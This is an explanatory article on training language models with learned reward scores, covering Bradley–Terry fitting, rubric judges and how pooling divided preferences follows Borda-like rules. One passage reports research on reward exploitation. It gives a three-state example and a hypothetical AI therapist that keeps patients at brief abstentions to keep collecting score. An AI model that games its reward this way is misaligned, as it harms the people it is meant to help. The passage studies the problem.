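# Training language models on a learned alignment score: as a reward and through pairs of outputs

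## What is an alignment scoring function, and how is it learned?

An alignment scoring function is a learned function that takes a prompt and a language model's output and returns a number indicating how well the output fits the preferences of the people the model should serve. Most papers call this function a reward model, and some call it a preference model. The number is called the alignment score, or just the score, and is written r(x, y) for prompt x and output y. The stakeholders are the people whose preferences the score should reflect, such as the users of a chatbot, the company that deploys it, or members of the public whom its answers affect.

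Developers want an alignment score because simple programs can't check much of what they ask a language model to write. A simple program can check a sum or run a test on a piece of code, but it can't check whether a condolence letter is tactful. People can judge that, and a scoring function learned from a limited number of their judgements can score any number of new outputs.

Training can use the score in two ways. Reinforcement learning uses it as the reward. The model writes an output, the scoring function rates it, and an update makes highly rated outputs more probable. Contrastive training uses the score only to decide which of two outputs for the same prompt the model should become more likely to write. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known contrastive method, can also use pairs that people have judged directly.

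### The model as a policy

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of an output's tokens gives the probability of the whole output. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, which reinforcement learning calls a policy. Training on a score moves probability from some outputs to others.

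Developers usually train a model on the score last, after training it on a large body of text and then on example answers that people wrote. The model before this last stage is called the reference policy, and most methods penalise the new policy for moving away from it. The usual measure of movement is the KL divergence. To estimate it, developers sample outputs from the new policy, divide each output's probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference policy, take the logarithm of each ratio, and average the results. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. A policy that stopped writing half of what it used to write, by probability, and doubled the probability of everything else would have a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain that the penalty is used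 because the score is imperfect, and a policy that drifts too far may exploit the score's weaknesses without getting any better.

### Learning a score from comparisons

The standard way to learn a score starts from comparisons between outputs. People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback. Developers also collect ideal answers written by annotators and ratings of single answers from one to five, but Lambert says that nearly everyone trains on comparisons and keeps ratings as supplementary data. Some comparison forms offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while Anthropic's early eight-point scale had no tie and so forced a choice. Developers then usually keep only which output was chosen and which was rejected.

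Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback. When prompted for the name of the South African president, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that political positions can change. The annotator chose the second answer. The prompt, the two answers and the choice together form one preference pair, and a training set contains many thousands of them.

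Developers usually build the scoring function from a language model. The model's final layer converts an internal summary of the text into probabilities for the next token. Developers replace this layer with a scalar head, which outputs a single number. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, the internal summary is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the simplest scalar head takes a weighted sum of them.

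What remains is to choose the weights so that the scores agree with the annotators' choices. For this, developers need an assumption about how scores lead to choices, and nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in score into a probability. Suppose the current weights score output a at 1.2 and output b at 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers a is σ(1), or 0.73. If the annotator chose a, the loss on this pair is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator chose b, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Training adjusts the weights, in the head and usually in the whole network beneath it, to minimize the average loss over all pairs. An annotator's choice changes the scores a good deal if the function gave it a low probability, but hardly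 at all if the function predicted it with near certainty.

The fitted gap measures how often people choose a over b, not how much better a is. If many people judged the same pair and 73 in 100 chose a, the loss would be lowest at a gap of ln(73/27), or about 1. A small improvement that everyone notices therefore produces a larger gap than a vital correction that only six in ten readers notice.

Comparisons also do not fix where zero lies. Adding 100 to both scores in the example gives 101.2 and 100.2, but the difference is still 1, so the loss does not change. Both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, so even adding a different constant for each prompt would not affect the fit. The data therefore determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for a piece of medical advice does not mean that the poem is the better answer. This does no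 harm when a model writes one answer per prompt, because adding the same constant to every answer's score cannot change which answer scores highest, but it matters more when scores are added up over many steps.

The best-known early application is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts, which yielded up to 36 pairs per prompt. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, because pairs from the same ranking closely resemble each other. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. Because the zero point of the scores was arbitrary, they also shifted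 the scores so that the answers their contractors had written averaged zero.

The contractors often disagreed. Those who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6 percent of comparisons, and a separate group agreed with one another on 77.3 percent. To test the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained the model on comparisons from four and tested it on the fifth. It predicted 72.4 percent of the choices of labellers in its training set and 69.6 percent of those in the group left out (guessing would give 50 percent). The model therefore predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller's choice would have. The figures date from 2022 and the reward model had six billion parameters, so they are useful mainly for a sense of scale.

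Some of that disagreement is noise. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, single labellers agreed with the researchers 72 percent of the time, and the majority of three labellers agreed 77 percent. Agreement ranged from about 65 percent, for the least proficient labellers and the hardest comparisons, to about 85 percent. Dropping the workers who agreed least with others did not improve the reward model. Averaging reduces careless errors, but it cannot remove real differences in what people want, and a single score has to combine those differences somehow.

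The score also depends on who judges the outputs and what they are asked to prioritise. The InstructGPT labellers had not written the prompts themselves, so they had to guess what the people who wrote them wanted. During training they put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluations the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A score fitted to the evaluation judgements would presumably have ranked some outputs differently. Lambert questions whether human preferences fit on one scale at all. Someone may prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, and no three scores can represent those preferences.

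### Judges and rubrics

By 2025 and 2026 many developers were obtaining scores without fitting a scalar head to comparisons. The simplest alternative is to prompt a capable language model, acting as a judge, to rate each output, for instance from 1 to 10. Another is to give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, such as "names the drug interaction" or "advises seeing a doctor". The judge marks each criterion as passed or failed. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses the simplest version, in which the score is the fraction of criteria that the output passes. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general form, a weighted sum of the criterion scores. Some developers also have a judge apply a written constitution of principles.

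*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these scores. A language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each prompt and labelled each item as essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). The score is the weight of the items passed divided by the total weight. If a rubric has one item of each kind, an answer that fails only the essential item scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66, compared with 0.75 under equal weights. In a second version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, with no fixed weights. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on each score and tested the trained models on 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians.

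Training on a bare 1–10 rating gave a HealthBench score of 23.9 percent. Letting the judge also compare the output with a reference answer raised the score to 31.7 percent. Using a rubric to guide the overall rating gave 32.0 percent if the model that wrote the rubric had not seen a reference answer and 35.9 percent if it had. Rubrics written by people did about as well, at 34.8 percent. HealthBench itself grades by rubric, which may favour models trained that way, but Gunjal and colleagues also found a relative gain of up to 7 percent over the bare rating on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. In their main experiments, criteria written for each prompt did better than a fixed list of generic criteria, and the single overall rating did better than the weighted sum, though the weighted sum is easier to inspect.

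Rubric scores have a natural zero, since an output that fails every criterion scores 0, but they lose information in a different way. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out that two answers with quite different failings can receive the same total. They also note that a criterion's fixed points reflect how much it should matter rather than how well it separates the answers being compared. If every sampled answer passes a criterion, that criterion can't help identify the best one. To address this, they use a statistical model from educational testing that estimates a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. This raised results on four sets of tasks by an average of 1.7 points.

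The other practical concern is the cost and time of running the judge, which training calls repeatedly. A small run can be inexpensive. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a judge cost of about $12 over 50 training steps, on 402 prompts with an average of 7.4 yes/no criteria each. The average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then slipped back. Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while some about content and facts stayed unmet. For larger runs, *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests using a probe, a light classifier, to read the verdict from a small model's internal activations instead of having a larger model write it out. A policy trained on the probe's scores reached 0.643 on a science rubric, against 0.594 for one trained with an eight-billion-parameter judge that wrote out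 its verdicts. The larger judge also took 10.7 times as long.

### Reward, value and what people compare

Whatever form the score takes, reinforcement learning treats it as a reward. The reward of a state, or situation, is how good it is to be in that state for its own sake. The value of a state is the reward one can expect to collect from then on. For example, having a train ticket has value but no reward for someone who only wants to arrive, because the ticket is useful only for getting there.

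People's choices reflect both what they want for its own sake and what they want as a means to something else. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. The assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second, but it can't tell from the choice alone which case it is in.

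They then ask what the usual fitting procedure learns from such choices. Suppose that people compare two short stretches of behaviour by adding up the rewards in each, plus the value of the state where it ends, and that the larger total wins with a probability given by the logistic function. The fitting procedure makes the same logistic assumption but leaves out the value of the final state. Now suppose that each comparison is between two single steps from the same starting state. Whatever the starting state contributes cancels, so the person's choice depends only on the difference in value between the two end states. The procedure can match that choice only if the difference between the end states' scores equals the difference in their values. If the comparisons connect all the states, the fitted score must equal the value function everywhere, up to a constant, and so it captures means as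 well as the ends it was supposed to capture.

The theorem assumes all of these conditions, along with unlimited data and a score that can be any number in any state. With longer stretches of behaviour, the fitted score mixes reward and value rather than measuring value alone.

A blend can be bad enough, as Marklund and colleagues demonstrate with an example of three states. An agent waits in a common state with reward 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε and brings it to an instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. It can stay there, or move on to a terminal goal with a large reward M, after which it drops back to the common state. The best policy always moves, and earns ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step on average. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the numbers behind the paper's own illustration, that comes to 1.12. The values follow from the same numbers:

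| State | True reward | Value (common state set to 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.8 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.9 |

An agent that uses the right-hand column as its reward can collect 16.8 per step by staying at the instrumental goal. Going round the full circuit would earn it only about 2.1 per step, because it would spend most of its time waiting in the common state. So it stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest of any policy. With these numbers, a score that is about 13 percent value and 87 percent reward is enough to produce this behaviour. By the general theorem, the same thing happens for any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, once M is large enough and ε small enough.

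The example is fragile because the state with the high reward is hard to revisit, while a state with low reward but high value is easy to stay in. Marklund and colleagues prove the result only for the three-state case and expect their exact definition of mixing to be too strict for real settings. They do point to a similar case in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

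Earlier work had already considered the idea that people compare prospects as well as rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) compared the usual assumption, that people prefer the stretch of behaviour with the larger sum of rewards, with one based on regret. Regret measures how far a stretch of behaviour falls short of the best available decisions, and it is zero if every action was optimal. For example, suppose one car is speeding towards a wall that it has not yet hit, and another escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The first has the better sum of rewards so far, but the second has the lower regret. Most people would presumably prefer the second.

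To test the two accounts, the researchers taught people a delivery game, in which a van crosses a grid towards a destination, and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. On the same logarithmic loss as before, where guessing scores 0.69, the sum of rewards scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. Regret predicts better, though both leave much of what people chose unexplained. The subjects had also learned the game's rewards in advance, unlike annotators of chatbot answers. Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited preferences based on regret are always enough to recover the best policies, while preferences based on summed reward sometimes are not. One reason is that the zero point of the reward is arbitrary. If each step gives −1 point until the player reaches a goal, adding 2 to every reward doesn't change any comparison between stretches of equal length, but it makes avoiding the goal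 forever the best policy.

In a sequel, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) judged the standard procedure less harshly than the means-as-ends theorem suggests. If preferences follow regret, they argue, the fitted function is the advantage of an action, which measures how much worse it is than the best action in the same state. An advantage is never above zero, so no loop of actions can have a positive total, and an agent that treats exact advantages as rewards still behaves optimally. In the three-state example, staying at the instrumental goal has an advantage of about −2.1 per step, so the agent moves on. This result differs from the theorem's because the score is attached to actions rather than states. A learned function, however, contains errors, and comparisons don't determine its zero point, so some loops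 may have a positive total, in which case the agent never finishes.

For language models, the danger depends on how often the policy collects the score. Most training treats a prompt and its answer as one complete step, so the policy collects the score once, and an annotator who prefers an answer because of what it will lead to gives useful guidance. A system that collects scores over a long conversation or a task of many steps can gain more by repeating an early step than by reaching the goal. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on choices between transcripts of professional sessions. Good therapists begin by having a patient resist a compulsion for a minute, so the learned score is likely to reward brief abstention. A cured patient leaves, and the policy collects no further score. The policy that scores best might therefore obtain repeated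 short abstentions and never build up to the longer ones that the cure requires.

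## How are many stakeholders' preferences combined into one score?

A scoring function fitted to comparisons gives each output one number, no matter how many people made the comparisons. If their preferences differ, fitting the function combines them by a rule that the developer may never have chosen.

Suppose that two outputs, A and B, answer the same prompt, and that each person values an output somewhere between 0 and 1. Sixty percent of people value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other 40 percent value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone picks the output they value more, A wins 60 percent of the comparisons, and Bradley–Terry fitting places A above B by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The pooled score therefore favours A, although B has the higher mean value and is far better for whichever group does worse:

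| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 60% | 40% |
| Mean value | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Value to the worse-off group | 0 | 0.9 |

The votes record which output each person prefers but not how strongly. The same votes could come from a different population, in which 60 percent value A at 1 and B at 0, and 40 percent value A at 0 and B at 0.1. A is then better on average, by 0.60 to 0.04. A method that uses only the 60–40 split gives the same result for both populations, so it can't choose well for both.

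Inconsistent choices help the pooled score reflect how strongly people care, because people are less consistent about things they barely care about. Suppose each person in the first population follows the Bradley–Terry model, with their own values as the scores. The majority now picks A only 52 percent of the time, since σ(0.1) is 0.52, while the minority picks B 73 percent of the time. A's share of all votes falls to 42 percent, and the pooled score favours B. This information is lost if choices are much more consistent. Multiplying everyone's values by 20 before applying the formula raises A's share to 53 percent, so the pooled score favours A again.

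### Pooled comparisons follow the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the scoring function's input, such as who the annotator is. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from well-off families. Most of these customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their choices makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gains a little, but poorer students lose information they need to pay for college.

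They also prove what pooling does in general. The Borda count of an output is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative:

Borda(y) = average over alternatives y′ of P(y preferred to y′).

They prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model ranks outputs in the same order as their Borda counts. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a finite set of outputs, and a function that can give each output any score. It holds even if no one's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

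*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives a short proof that the fitted scores rank outputs by average win rate. Where the loss is lowest, the scores correctly predict each output's average win rate. All outputs face the same mix of opponents, so one output has a higher predicted win rate than another only if it has a higher score.

With just two outputs, Borda count is the same as majority vote, but adding a third can change which one ranks first. If everyone values a new output C at 0.5, and people again always pick what they value more, A beats B and C by 60 to 40 each, for a Borda count of 0.6. B loses to A by the same margin but beats C unanimously, so its count is 0.7. B now has the highest pooled score, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed and C is nobody's favourite. A is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats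 every other head-to-head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists passing over such an option among Borda's known failures. In this case, however, choosing B over A raises mean value from 0.60 to 0.94.

Keeping only the majority's choice on each pair can undo the gain. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers do this after collecting several votes per pair. Fitting scores to these majority labels ranks outputs by how many head-to-head contests they win, a method called the Copeland rule. Output A wins both of its contests, so it returns to first place.

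Borda count tends to favour outputs that few people object to. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values long at 0, medium at 1 and short at 4. The third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33, while medium ones average 1. But if readers choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, medium beats each of the others in 50.3 percent of comparisons, so it has the highest Borda count.

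The ranking also depends on which alternatives the developer sampled, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues tested this on 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, estimating how much each political group valued each answer. Changing how often the alternatives appeared could alter the Borda ranking in 306 questions and the top answer in 136.

Near-copies cause a similar problem. A language model often writes the same answer in many wordings, and each wording enters the data as a separate alternative. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that most of the theory treats these alternatives as unrelated. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that weights each output by how much of the space of possible outputs lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so near-copies each count for less. The developer still has to decide how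 to measure closeness.

### When the scoring function must generalise

The Borda theorem assumes that each output's score can be set independently, but a real scoring function uses the same weights for every output. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest such function, in which an output's score is a weighted sum of a fixed list of features. This is the case when developers train a scalar head and leave the language model beneath it unchanged. They assume that every voter ranks all the outputs and that, for each voter, some weighted sum reproduces that ranking exactly.

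Ge and colleagues apply two axioms from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. Pareto optimality requires that if every voter ranks a above b, the combined ranking does too. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some weighted sum can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule returns that ranking. They prove that fitting the weights by minimizing a convex loss can violate both axioms. The result covers the Bradley–Terry loss and most common alternatives.

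Violating the first axiom is more surprising, since Borda count always respects unanimity. It happens because all comparisons are fitted with the same weights. The loss falls as margins widen, even for pairs already in the correct order, so widening the margins on many comparisons may lower it more than ordering one unanimous pair correctly.

The theorem proves that such cases exist but not how common they are. Halpern and colleagues concede that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice, and report later work that extends the failure to richer scoring functions. In the linear case, Ge and colleagues construct a rule, based on Copeland's, that satisfies both axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates them less often than linear Bradley–Terry fitting on synthetic and real preferences, although doing this efficiently for many outputs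 remains an open problem.

### How much value can pooling lose?

A method can violate an axiom without doing much harm, so it helps to measure the harm directly. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the highest mean value any policy could achieve to the mean value of the policy the method produces. Choosing A in the 60/40 example gives a ratio of 0.94/0.60, or 1.57.

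Their model has a single prompt and a finite set of outputs. Each person values every output between 0 and 1, and prefers a to b with probability σ(β(u(a) − u(b))), where u is that person's value and β measures how consistently people choose. The number of comparisons goes to infinity. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

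The proof uses a small minority that values one output at 1 and the rest at 0, and a large majority that slightly prefers every other output to that one. With the right balance between the groups, every comparison splits 50–50, so no one can tell from the votes which output has the highest mean value.

If the policy can move as far from the reference policy as it likes, Borda count guarantees a distortion of at most D(β) squared. RLHF, meaning reinforcement learning on a score learned from human judgements, then has the same guarantee. The formulas give these values:

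| β | Chance of picking an output worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss is small when people choose noisily but can be much larger when they choose consistently. Gölz and colleagues also prove that Borda's worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to β, at about twice the rate of the lowest possible distortion.

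A limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy can greatly increase the distortion of RLHF. Suppose that most comparisons involve an output c that the reference policy almost never writes. Fitting the score to those comparisons may make it rank two other outputs, a and b, in the wrong order, because they are rarely compared with each other. The limit keeps the policy from moving far enough to adopt c, so its output depends on how the score ranks a and b. In examples of this kind, the distortion grows exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large it can get if developers draw the comparison pairs from the reference policy.

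A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion, with or without the limit. It looks for a policy whose outputs, on average, win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other permitted policy, and it uses no score. The low distortion is a guarantee about the worst case only, so another method can do better in a particular case. In the example with A, B and C, if people choose very consistently, Nash learning selects A because A beats both rivals, but Borda count selects B, which has a higher mean value.

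### Keeping stakeholders apart

All these results concern one pool of anonymous votes. Other designs score each person or group separately, then combine the scores with an explicit rule called a welfare function, usually the mean, the product or the minimum. If one output gives everybody a score of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1, the means are equal, but the product and the minimum are higher for the first output.

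*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker et al., 2022) used this approach to write statements that a group with divided opinions could accept. A model predicted how much each member would like a candidate statement, and a welfare function combined the predictions. MaxMin-RLHF (2024) learns a separate score for each group and trains the policy to raise the lowest one.

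The minimum depends on where each group's zero lies, which comparisons do not determine. In the 60/40 example, the majority's comparisons can show at most that it values A 0.1 above B, so a fit could equally well give that group scores of −1 for A and −1.1 for B. If the minority's scores stay at 0 for A and 1 for B, the lowest score is −1 under A and −1.1 under B, so the minimum now favours A. The mean still favours B by 0.34. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's scores, possibly with a constant added, gives the same ranking for every set of scores that fits the preferences. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group therefore needs a common zero from some other source, such as ratings or a baseline answer that counts as zero for everyone.

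Separate scores also require data that link each comparison to a person. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two outputs from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. In simple models, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the full distribution of preferences, which can then be used to calculate any welfare function.

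When each person provides only a few comparisons, developers have to pool information across people. PAL (2024) learns a small number of prototype preferences and describes each person as a mixture of them. A method in Halpern and colleagues' survey doesn't need to know who made each comparison. It learns a small set of scoring functions whose weighted rankings match the population's preferences. If 60 percent of people prefer A, then scoring functions carrying 60 percent of the weight should rank A higher. The developer can sample from the resulting policies so that different views appear in proportion, or show several answers side by side.

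Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy whose outputs depend on which of several overlapping groups the user belongs to. With enough data, each group gets the same guarantee, D(β), measured against the best fixed policy for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it also grows as the smallest group shrinks. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The developer has to name the groups in advance, and people who share preferences but aren't a named group get no guarantee of their own.

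### Choosing whose votes count

A developer can change who votes without changing how the votes are combined. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) borrow the lottery used to select citizens' assemblies. They used PRISM, the public feedback dataset behind the example about South Africa's president, because it records the raters' demographics. Their pool had 1,394 raters and 57,750 preference pairs. They set quotas to match US adults on seven attributes, including age, education and religion. The lottery draws panels of 145 that meet the quotas, and it gives the rater least likely to be selected as high a chance as possible.

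In the "hard panel" version, the researchers drew one panel and trained only on its 5,737 pairs. The "soft panel" version keeps everyone's pairs but weights each rater by their chance of being selected, which gives the average of the hard-panel objective over all possible draws. Both versions first average the loss over each rater's pairs, so people who made more comparisons don't have more influence.

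Sana and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, using the same number of updates in each condition. For the test, GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions based on a 75-clause constitution that an earlier project drew up with about 1,000 US adults. GPT-5.2 then ranked the answers to each question five times. The hard-panel model beat the model trained on the full pool in 61.8 percent of comparisons, and the soft-panel model beat it in 52.0 percent. The hard-panel model also won 57.6 percent of comparisons with a model trained on data from 230 raters whom PRISM labels as representative of the US.

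Representativeness probably doesn't explain all of this improvement. The soft panel has the same demographic target as the hard panel, yet gained far less. Part of the hard panel's lead may therefore come from the particular panel the researchers drew, or from repeated training on a small dataset. The researchers checked whether larger changes to the model's weights explained the lead, and found the same order after reducing the number of updates. The full-pool model also lacked the adjustment for raters who made more comparisons, so even the soft panel's small gain may not be purely demographic. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in PRISM's US sample.

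In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) write rubrics from several viewpoints. They prompt a language model to write criteria in turn as a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. Each role contributes three to seven yes/no criteria and weights each one from 1 to 3. The researchers pool the criteria and delete only exact duplicates, so a concern that several roles express in different words counts more than once. The score is again the weighted share of criteria passed.

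RewardBench-2 tests scoring functions on cases that each have several wrong answers. When the small model Qwen2.5-3B both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, it picked the better answers in 51.2 percent of cases with the pooled rubric and 40.3 percent with a rubric from one generic evaluator. Asking the generic evaluator five times and pooling the results yielded 43.9 percent, so most of the gain came from the different roles rather than the larger number of criteria. The researchers then trained the same model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using rubrics written by GPT-4o as the reward. Its score on HealthBench-Hard rose from 25.6 to 32.1 percent with the pooled rubric and to 28.7 percent with the best single-evaluator rubric. On BiGGen Bench, a broader test of writing and reasoning, its score rose from 57.8 to 63.7 with the pooled rubric and to 62.0 with the single-evaluator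 rubric.

These results show that role prompts help a language model generate more criteria, but they don't show that the score reflects more people's preferences, because one model played all five roles and no patient or teacher took part. The pooling rule is a weighted sum in which a role that writes seven criteria usually has more influence than one that writes three. Real stakeholders would therefore have a reason to write long rubrics.

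### Training directly on divided preferences

DPO can train directly on people's choices, without a separate scoring function, but it has the same problem. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the higher an output's Borda count, the more DPO increases its probability relative to the reference policy. They also prove that no method can learn the ranking by mean value from anonymous comparisons if there are at least two outputs and two types of person whose choice probabilities vary continuously with their values.

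Developers need only a little extra information, pairs of comparisons by the same person, to estimate how much people's preferences vary and add a correction to the DPO loss. In a small simulation, this correction moved the policy closer to the one with the highest mean value, though the result was still an approximation.

The mean can be recovered exactly if someone of every type judges every pair, but the method uses only the pairs on which all types agree. For Bradley–Terry choosers, the odds that everyone picks a rather than b are e raised to the sum of their differences in value. Unanimous verdicts therefore give the sum, and hence the mean. In the summary example, the three readers' differences between medium and short are 1, −3 and 1, which sum to −1. They agree only 9.4 percent of the time, but when they do, they pick short 73 percent of the time. Short also has the higher true mean,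 whereas the pooled votes slightly favoured medium.

Discarding nine-tenths of the labels wastes a lot of data, but Shirali and colleagues prove that it is unavoidable for losses of this kind. With more than three types of Bradley–Terry chooser, any loss that depends on the outputs only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference policy can reliably find the best policy only if it ignores every pair on which people disagree.

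To measure the method's benefit, the researchers relabelled a public dataset with three artificial raters who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Ordinary DPO matched the mean preference on 67.4 percent of test pairs, and training on unanimous labels raised this to 71.7 percent. The same change improved a separate scoring function from 89.6 to 93.9 percent. The researchers redrew the labels for each pair until all three raters agreed, so these results don't account for the data a real project would lose by discarding pairs on which raters disagreed.

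They suggest a more practical method for developers who know each rater's type. The developers fit a scoring function for each type, average the scores, relabel the pairs with the average and then run DPO. This uses all the data and avoids reinforcement learning, but it requires training and storing several scoring functions.

### Can one number represent everyone's values?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to reducing values to one scale. Some values may be incomparable, so that a person judges neither of two outputs better but doesn't judge them equal either. For example, someone might be unable to rank a blunt, accurate letter against a kind but vague one. If the two were equal, correcting a typo in one would make it the better letter, but the person may still be unable to choose. If a comparison form requires a choice, the person picks almost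 at random, and the scoring function treats the result as indifference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have stakeholders negotiate standards suited to the system's role.

A model has to write something, so every training method ranks outputs in practice. This is a good reason to accept a score as a tool for making decisions, but it doesn't make the score a faithful record of anyone's values. Shirali and colleagues make the same distinction and say that nobody should use trained policies to find out what a population wants. Negotiated standards don't remove the difficulty, since somebody must still decide what happens when two standards conflict.

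Pooling people's preferences can create a related problem even if each person ranks everything consistently. Suppose a third of people rank a above b above c, a third rank b above c above a, and a third rank c above a above b. Two-thirds of people then prefer a to b, two-thirds prefer b to c, and two-thirds prefer c to a. The fitted scores are all equal, so they don't reflect any of these majorities. Nash learning uses the pairwise comparisons directly and produces each output a third of the time.

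### What if annotators vote strategically?

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators may have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as the example with A, B and C shows. If everyone votes honestly, B is the Borda winner. If the 60 percent who prefer A pretend to prefer C to B, B's count falls from 0.7 to 0.4, C's rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and A wins with an unchanged 0.6. Each member of that majority gains 0.1, but mean value falls from 0.94 to 0.60.

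A hired annotator who judges a few hundred of many thousands of pairs has little influence on the result and usually little interest in it, so this threat seems minor for ordinary labelling. It becomes serious when the annotators are organised groups with a stake in the product, and many proposals for broader participation would bring in such groups.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that, with k participants, any method that makes honesty everyone's best strategy can do k times worse than the best policy. The paper proposes a partial defence against dishonesty, based on the median of participants' estimates. Someone whose estimate is already above the median can't raise it by exaggerating, whereas exaggeration always moves a mean. However, the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, and in the 60/40 example it would match the majority's preference.

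### What are the annotators there to do?

So far, every vote has stood for a stakeholder's preference. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that annotators can have other roles, and that the role determines how to count their votes. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or, as a representative sample of the public, they may have the authority to decide how the system should behave.

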